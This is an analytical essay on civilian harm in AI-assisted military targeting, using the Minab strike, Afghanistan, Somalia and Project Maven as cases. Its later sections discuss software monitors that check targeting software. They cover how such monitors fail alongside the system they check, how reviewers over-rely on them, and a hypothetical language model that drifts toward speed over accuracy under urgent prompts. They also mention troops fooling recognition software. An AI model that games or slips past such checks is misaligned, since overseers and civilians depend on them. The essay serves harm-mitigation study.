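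Mistakes about people are also much harder to discover afterwards. Journalists could visit Minab, count the dead and compare satellite pictures. If the Israeli army killed a man because of a wrong score, his family might insist that he was a civilian while the army still listed him as a militant, and an outsider might be unable to tell who was right. This is one reason the 10% figure remains disputed while nobody seriously doubts that the Minab building was a school.

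Even so, the Minab strike does not show how many of the first 1,000 targets were wrong. This error became widely known because it killed more than a hundred children. If another outdated label had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, probably nobody outside Iran would have heard about it.

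## Can verification protect civilians without losing real targets?

A stricter reviewer spares civilians but misses more real targets, while a better-informed reviewer can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Records from past wars help show which mistakes better information might have prevented, but they are much less useful for estimating how many real targets a precaution causes forces to miss.

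### More than 2,000 incidents

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, has spent years studying how US forces kill civilians. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis in which researchers sorted more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations into 12 pathways to harm. Devitt (2022) explains that these fall into two groups, misidentification, in which forces mistake civilians for a target and attack them, and collateral damage, in which forces harm people near a target.

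Some of the deaths followed a deliberate decision that the military gain was worth them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, attributes the vast majority to human error. People attached intelligence to the wrong place or person, read hostile intent into harmless behaviour, or missed signs that civilians were present.

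Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA. In one case, forces in an area of daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew who thought they were preventing an attack fired on a convoy carrying women and children.

This limits what checking a target's identity can achieve. If reviewers had caught 60% of those misidentifications, they would have prevented about 30% of the casualties. Preventing the rest would have required other measures, such as checking who was nearby. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that the 2021 Kabul drone strike involved both problems. The team mistook an aid worker for a fighter and failed to see children outside the frame of the video, whom it would have missed even if he had been a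 bomber.

Lewis's records cover only attacks that harmed civilians. They leave out attacks that went as planned or were called off, so they cannot show what share of proposed targets was wrong or how many fighters escaped because of caution.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Greater caution alone would be expected to reduce successes, so the rise suggests that the troops had better information, or perhaps easier missions. Crootof gives no figures, and a correlation cannot establish that protecting civilians made the missions succeed. But it does count against the idea that an army can reduce civilian deaths only by accepting more failed operations.

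### Restraint in Afghanistan

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan offers a more direct test because its commanders tightened the rules on using force. By 2007, American leaders had begun to recognise that civilian casualties were undermining the mission, and commanders issued directives to reduce them. International forces still killed 828 civilians in 2008, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. Commanders then called for greater restraint, which became known as "courageous restraint". The US rules of engagement tolerated fewer incidental civilian deaths than the law allowed, as Corn notes in *The New Defense Department Plan to Curb Civilian Harm*.

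It is unclear how many lives this saved. Shortland found in *Recounting the Dead* that the international force caused fewer civilian casualties overall between 2010 and 2013, although the result differed between air and ground operations. The amount of fighting also changed during those years, so the rules may not explain the whole fall. Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard, who studied the problem for the US military in 2011, said the directives had been "less than ideally effective", according to Type Investigations (2013).

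The blog Informed Comment (2010) reported that an Afghan human rights group counted 1,074 civilians killed in the first half of 2010, up from 1,059 a year earlier. The count covers all war-related deaths, including those caused by insurgents, so the increase does not show that the new rules failed.

Soldiers complained that restraint put them in greater danger. This is plausible, since a patrol under fire from a farmhouse may have to hold back until it knows whether a family is inside, while the gunmen can keep shooting or escape. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* presents a report that rejects the claim of greater danger because no empirical evidence supports it. But a lack of evidence does not show that there was no added risk. To measure the rules' effects, researchers would have to compare similar units in similar places under different rules, and count both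 the soldiers hurt and the insurgents who escaped. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the rules in Afghanistan made the force less effective.

Commanders also had a military reason for restraint, because mistakes can create enemies. According to War on the Rocks, a respected elder in one district had strongly supported the American presence. A personal rival falsely told US forces that the elder was an enemy, they hunted him, and he began a deadly insurrection.

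A 2010 study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research examined the link between civilian deaths and later attacks. Informed Comment took it to mean that NATO's operations were strengthening the insurgency and that President Obama had been wrong to escalate the war. Attacks that follow civilian deaths are evidence for the first claim, but the second needs further evidence because the attacks don't show how strong the insurgency would have been with fewer troops.

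If wrongful strikes do create fighters, a review hurts the army less than the number of real targets it rejects suggests. In the worked example, the first reviewer lost 0.75 real targets for each wrongful approval averted. If every wrongful approval leads to a strike, and each of those strikes creates one new fighter on average, the army ends up with fewer enemies by keeping the reviewer. The third reviewer lost 4.2 real targets for each wrongful approval averted, so a wrongful strike would have to create more than 4.2 fighters on average for that review to leave the army with fewer enemies.

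Counting fighters is a crude measure, because a new recruit may be less dangerous than a commander who escapes. The effect is also probably weaker in a war between regular armies, which don't rely on angry neighbours for recruits.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In Somalia, US forces introduced AI at about the same time as they loosened the rules. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of the results in November 2026. The analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after December 2017, when Katrina Manson says Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

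| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths were due to the increase in deaths per strike.

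The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). These numbers are small, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed.

Several other changes could explain a real increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and his administration relaxed that standard. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first term.

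A separate investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, also using Airwars data, examined 884 air operations by US and US-led forces in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation for The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes firm conclusions almost impossible. Palantir responded to the investigation by calling Maven's technology "critical"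 to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures do not support that claim.

The software's first models correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, according to an Intercept passage quoted in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

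Shabibi also describes a case in which the software seems to have worked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost his right arm, and the two friends who were driving him home died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

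If Barakat's account is right, the software had correctly found a vehicle, but finding it could not establish who was inside. With better detection, an army misses fewer targets and people have more objects to verify.

### Evidence from another source

As the drone-footage example showed, evidence that the software did not use can reduce both wrongful strikes and missed targets. Suppose a man's file makes it 80% likely that he is a fighter, which is odds of four to one. An informant recognises 80% of fighters and wrongly accuses 20% of civilians. If the informant says the man is a fighter, the odds rise to 16 to one, or about 94%. If the informant says he is not, they fall to one to one, or 50%, and the army should keep investigating.

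A second informant with the same record could raise the odds to 64 to one if that informant knows the man independently. The odds stay at 16 to one if the second informant only heard the claim from the first. For example, the Afghan elder's rival could easily have found two cousins to repeat his story.

Devitt and colleagues describe a method for this problem called TIDY. It groups sources with similar traits, such as affiliation or location, since they are likely to report the same thing. It then consults sources from different groups and gives less weight to those with a poor record. The method works within a budget, because each enquiry uses resources and may put somebody at risk. An army using it might check only one set of phone records and spend the rest of the budget on a drone or an informant.

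Gathering new evidence about a target takes longer than rereading its file, so an army can lose fleeting targets while it checks. It also requires drones, translators and people on the ground, who may be in danger if the enemy discovers them. Adding reviewers does not give an army these resources.

Independent evidence also has to be about the right object. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, suggest software that warns a drone crew when it has started following a different vehicle by mistake. This could prevent both a wrongful strike and a missed target, since the crew would spare the wrong vehicle and might still find the right one. The crew would have to tolerate some false alarms during a pursuit.

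### Warnings about old files

To warn about old data, the system records when someone last confirmed what a building is used for. If that was too long ago, it holds the file until an analyst has looked at a newer picture. The recorded date must be the date of the last real inspection. Otherwise, an analyst could clear the warning by copying an old description into a new file, without correcting the mistake.

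Lewis and Ilachinski propose a version in which software also compares recent pictures with those planners used for an earlier estimate of civilian harm, and flags differences such as additional vehicles near a building.

A flag from such software should prompt a check rather than cancel an attack. Suppose an army has 1,000 buildings on its list, 20 of which have become civilian. The software flags 18 of those 20, but it also flags 147 of the 980 real targets because of changes such as a new shed or a parked lorry. If every flag removed a building from the list, the army would lose about eight real targets for each wrongful strike prevented.

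If an analyst with a current picture examines the 165 flagged buildings instead, and catches 80% of the civilian ones but wrongly rejects 2% of the others, the army prevents 14 wrongful strikes and loses only three real targets. These checks take about 28 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 167 hours for the whole list. However, the software missed two of the civilian buildings, and nobody looks at them again.

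Too many warnings can also lead people to ignore them or turn them off. Devitt describes an experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company had turned down the car's safety settings because they seemed oversensitive and distracted the test drivers. The settings were only part of the cause, since the software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian and the driver was on her phone. An army with 1,000 targets to strike by morning should expect similar pressure to silence warnings.

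### Protected sites and emblems

Armies keep no-strike lists of hospitals and other protected places, but staff do not always check them in time. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, although it was on their no-strike list, and killed at least 42 people. Devitt and colleagues note that this was an urgent attack to defend troops on the ground, and that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen also came at short notice.

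Software can compare a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites almost instantly, which reduces false positives without giving a fleeting target time to leave. However, an attacking force can miss real targets if a match automatically rules out an attack, because a building may lose its protection when fighters use it. A match should therefore pause the attack until a commander has seen the warning and recorded a reason for going ahead.

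The software can only match places that are on the list. Medical staff may set up a clinic in a tent or move to another building, and the army may not hear about it. Whiteflag, an open communications protocol, is meant to let aid organisations report their locations in messages that recipients can authenticate and nobody can secretly alter. The messages can be encrypted, which matters because some forces attack hospitals on purpose. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria have done so. Whiteflag has reached level five of nine on a scale of technological readiness, so it still needs testing in realistic operations.

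Emblem recognition can protect places missing from the list. The software marks objects such as tents and trucks in video, checks them for a red cross or red crescent, and alerts the operator if it finds one. Devitt and colleagues demonstrated this on pictures of a mobile military hospital, and Lewis and Ilachinski say the Australian armed forces have tried it in the field.

The alert reduces false positives, but it sometimes stops a lawful attack, either because the software mistakes something else for an emblem or because fighters paint one on an ammunition lorry. Misusing the emblem is unlawful, but an enemy might do it more often if the emblem reliably stopped attacks. People can also evade recognition software. In a Pentagon test that Crootof mentions, eight Marines avoided detection by software trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended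 to be a fir tree.

Software also cannot find a coloured emblem that an infrared picture does not show. The aircraft needs a second camera to detect the colour, and that camera may not work in dust or darkness.

### Dividing the reviewers' time

An army can also make better use of its reviewers by spending less time on fleeting targets and more on fixed ones. Suppose ten reviewers have an hour to check 50 buildings and ten missile launchers. If they spend ten minutes on each target and half of the launchers drive away within ten minutes, the army loses five launchers. If they check the launchers first, for two minutes each, only one or two drive away. The reviewers then have almost 12 minutes for each building, or half an hour if the buildings can wait until tomorrow.

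This way, the army lets fewer launchers escape and approves fewer strikes on civilian buildings. But the short check is likely to mistake more civilian lorries for launchers, and the attacks on hospitals in Yemen suggest that hurried decisions are already more dangerous than slower ones. The army can offset some of this risk by, for example, mapping hospitals and aid convoys before the fighting starts and having software compare each vehicle's position with the map. It should also apply the short check only to targets that are about to disappear.

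For fixed targets, there may be time for a separate team to argue against the attack. Ordinary reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the proposal, and confirmation bias can lead them to answer yes. Crootof blames this bias for both the 2015 hospital attack and the Kabul drone strike. In the Kabul case, an opposing team would have started by assuming that the driver was a civilian, then asked who might employ him and why an ordinary worker would be loading containers.

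A review team should mainly reduce false positives. If the team could veto targets, it would probably reject many real ones, because almost any set of phone records has an innocent explanation. The army can limit this loss by requiring the team to name a check that would settle the matter and letting someone else decide after seeing the result. The team needs its own analysts and hours of their time. It is unclear how many mistakes such teams would catch. If their members lose every argument, the procedure may become a formality.

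### Can software check software?

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the functions look for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed, and that they have already caught some anomalies. The source is anonymous and gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many of the anomalies were real errors or how many errors the functions missed.

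One objection to using software to check software is that the second program will repeat the first one's mistakes. If both programs read only the database entry that described the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, both will accept it. People who share evidence have the same problem. A program that searched other databases might have found the note an analyst left in 2019, which a human reviewer who read only the main file could not have found.

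Using different data may not be enough if the two programs work in the same way. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a language model that helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers phrase their requests urgently, and this leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, a problem that nobody had noticed in testing. A checking program that used the same model and took instructions from the same officers could fail in the same way.

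The checking program should therefore use a different model where possible, and receive the evidence without the first program's score or the officers' comments. The army can also test whether the two programs make the same mistakes by running both on old target files, some of them known errors such as the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade. The files must include real targets too, since a program that rejects every target would otherwise get a perfect score. Preparing these tests takes skilled staff, and the army has to keep replacing the files so that developers don't design the software around them.

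A second danger is that people will check less carefully because they expect the software to catch errors. Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike, and it did not. Once a system does flag some errors, people have more reason to treat the lack of a warning as approval. Devitt and colleagues describe protective software as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a person would do, which may not hold if people rely on it this way.

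Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 of 100 wrong proposals, and new software catches half of those the reviewer misses, so together they catch 80. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30, they still catch 65. If the reviewer catches fewer than 20, they catch fewer than the 60 the reviewer originally caught alone. The experiments on automation bias give no reason to assume reviewers will always stay above that level, so the army should measure the person and the software together.

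Reviewers will also miss real targets if they accept the software's objections without thinking. As with warnings about old files, an objection is most useful when it specifies what the reviewer should check next.

### Auditing what reviewers reject

Judging any of these designs properly requires counting both wrongful strikes and wrongly rejected targets. An army may learn about a wrongful strike from journalists or grieving relatives, but when a reviewer wrongly rejects a fighter as a target, usually nobody finds out. An audit that examines only approved targets will therefore always make greater caution look like an improvement.

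The solution is to thoroughly investigate random samples of both approved and rejected proposals. In the worked example, the first reviewer approved 895 proposals and rejected 105. Suppose auditors find that nine of 200 sampled approvals were wrong and that 21 of 50 sampled rejections were of real targets. At those rates, the reviewer made about 40 wrongful approvals and 44 wrongful rejections in total.

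From this, the army can calculate both rates it needs. The reviewer rejected about 61 of the roughly 101 wrong proposals, so the detection rate is about 60%. The reviewer also rejected about 44 of the 899 correct proposals, so the wrongful rejection rate is about 5%. If the auditors had looked only at approved targets, they would have known that 4.5% were wrong, but not whether this was because the reviewer was good or because the software had made few mistakes.

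Nine errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true share of roughly 2% to 8%, so the detection rate could be from about 45% to 75%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but each case may take hours of work by people who did not take part in the original decision. They also need evidence that the reviewer did not have.

Investigating rejected proposals means watching many civilians, but it can also recover some lost targets, because the army can reconsider a man if new evidence shows that he is a fighter. When there is time, auditors can also investigate approved targets before an attack, which protects the people in the sample and avoids having to identify the dead afterwards.

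Even this audit would miss the fighters whom the software never proposed. To estimate how many there are, the army would have to investigate a random sample of everyone else. In a city with a million residents and 1,000 unrecognised fighters, it would find about one fighter for every 1,000 people it investigated. Such a search is hardly practical and would intrude on many civilians.

### Learning during the war

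Tests before a war cannot reveal every mistake, so Kwik recommends reassessing military AI repeatedly while it is in use. He imagines drones that misidentify civilians only when the camera captures a pattern on their traditional clothes from a certain angle. The army has tested the drones on local clothing without finding this flaw, but several platoons then report similar mistakes.

A platoon that sees one such death in 100 flights may regard it as an accident. If five platoons pool their reports, they have five similar deaths in 500 flights, and somebody can look for what the victims had in common. The army can then warn every unit, restrict the drones in that region or withdraw them until engineers have fixed the fault. This reduces false positives, but an army that withdraws the drones may miss real targets in the meantime. It will miss fewer if it can identify the exact conditions in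 which the system fails.

Kwik presents all this as best practice for armies that act in good faith, not as a clear legal requirement. He accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable, but argues that the next one can often be prevented. That depends on units reporting their mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment.

Lewis told PBS that the US military has procedures for preventing civilian casualties, but that flaws in them produce the same patterns "again and again". Part of the problem was organisational. According to RAND, nobody at the Pentagon in early 2022 had the job of learning from civilian harm. The Air Force already ran safety investigations without assigning punishment and quickly used the results to prepare for new missions, and RAND suggested treating civilian harm the same way. The Pentagon's August 2022 plan created staff and institutions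 for this purpose, but Hegseth later cut most of them.
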